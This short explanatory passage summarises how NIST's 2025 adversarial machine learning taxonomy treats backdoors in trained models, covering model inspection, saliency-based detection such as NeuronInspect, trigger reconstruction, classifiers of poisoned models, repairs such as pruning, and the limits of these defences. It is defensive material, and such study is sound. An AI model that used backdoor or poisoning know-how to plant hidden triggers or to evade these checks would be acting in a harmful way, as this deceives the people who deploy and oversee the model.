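The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosted TrojAI's public leaderboard, covers backdoors in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The taxonomy describes model inspection as analysing a trained model before deployment to determine whether someone has poisoned it. It cites Huang and colleagues' NeuronInspect, which compares the saliency maps of different classes, as an early example. NIST therefore counts explanations as one way to look for a backdoor, alongside reconstructing the trigger and training classifiers to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The taxonomy lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as possible repairs once a defender has found a backdoor.

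NIST also warns that most of these defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Triggers that depend on the meaning of an image, or that change from one input to the next, are a challenge for both trigger reconstruction and model inspection. Training a classifier to recognize backdoored models can require thousands of example models. NIST concludes that stronger defences against backdoors need more research.
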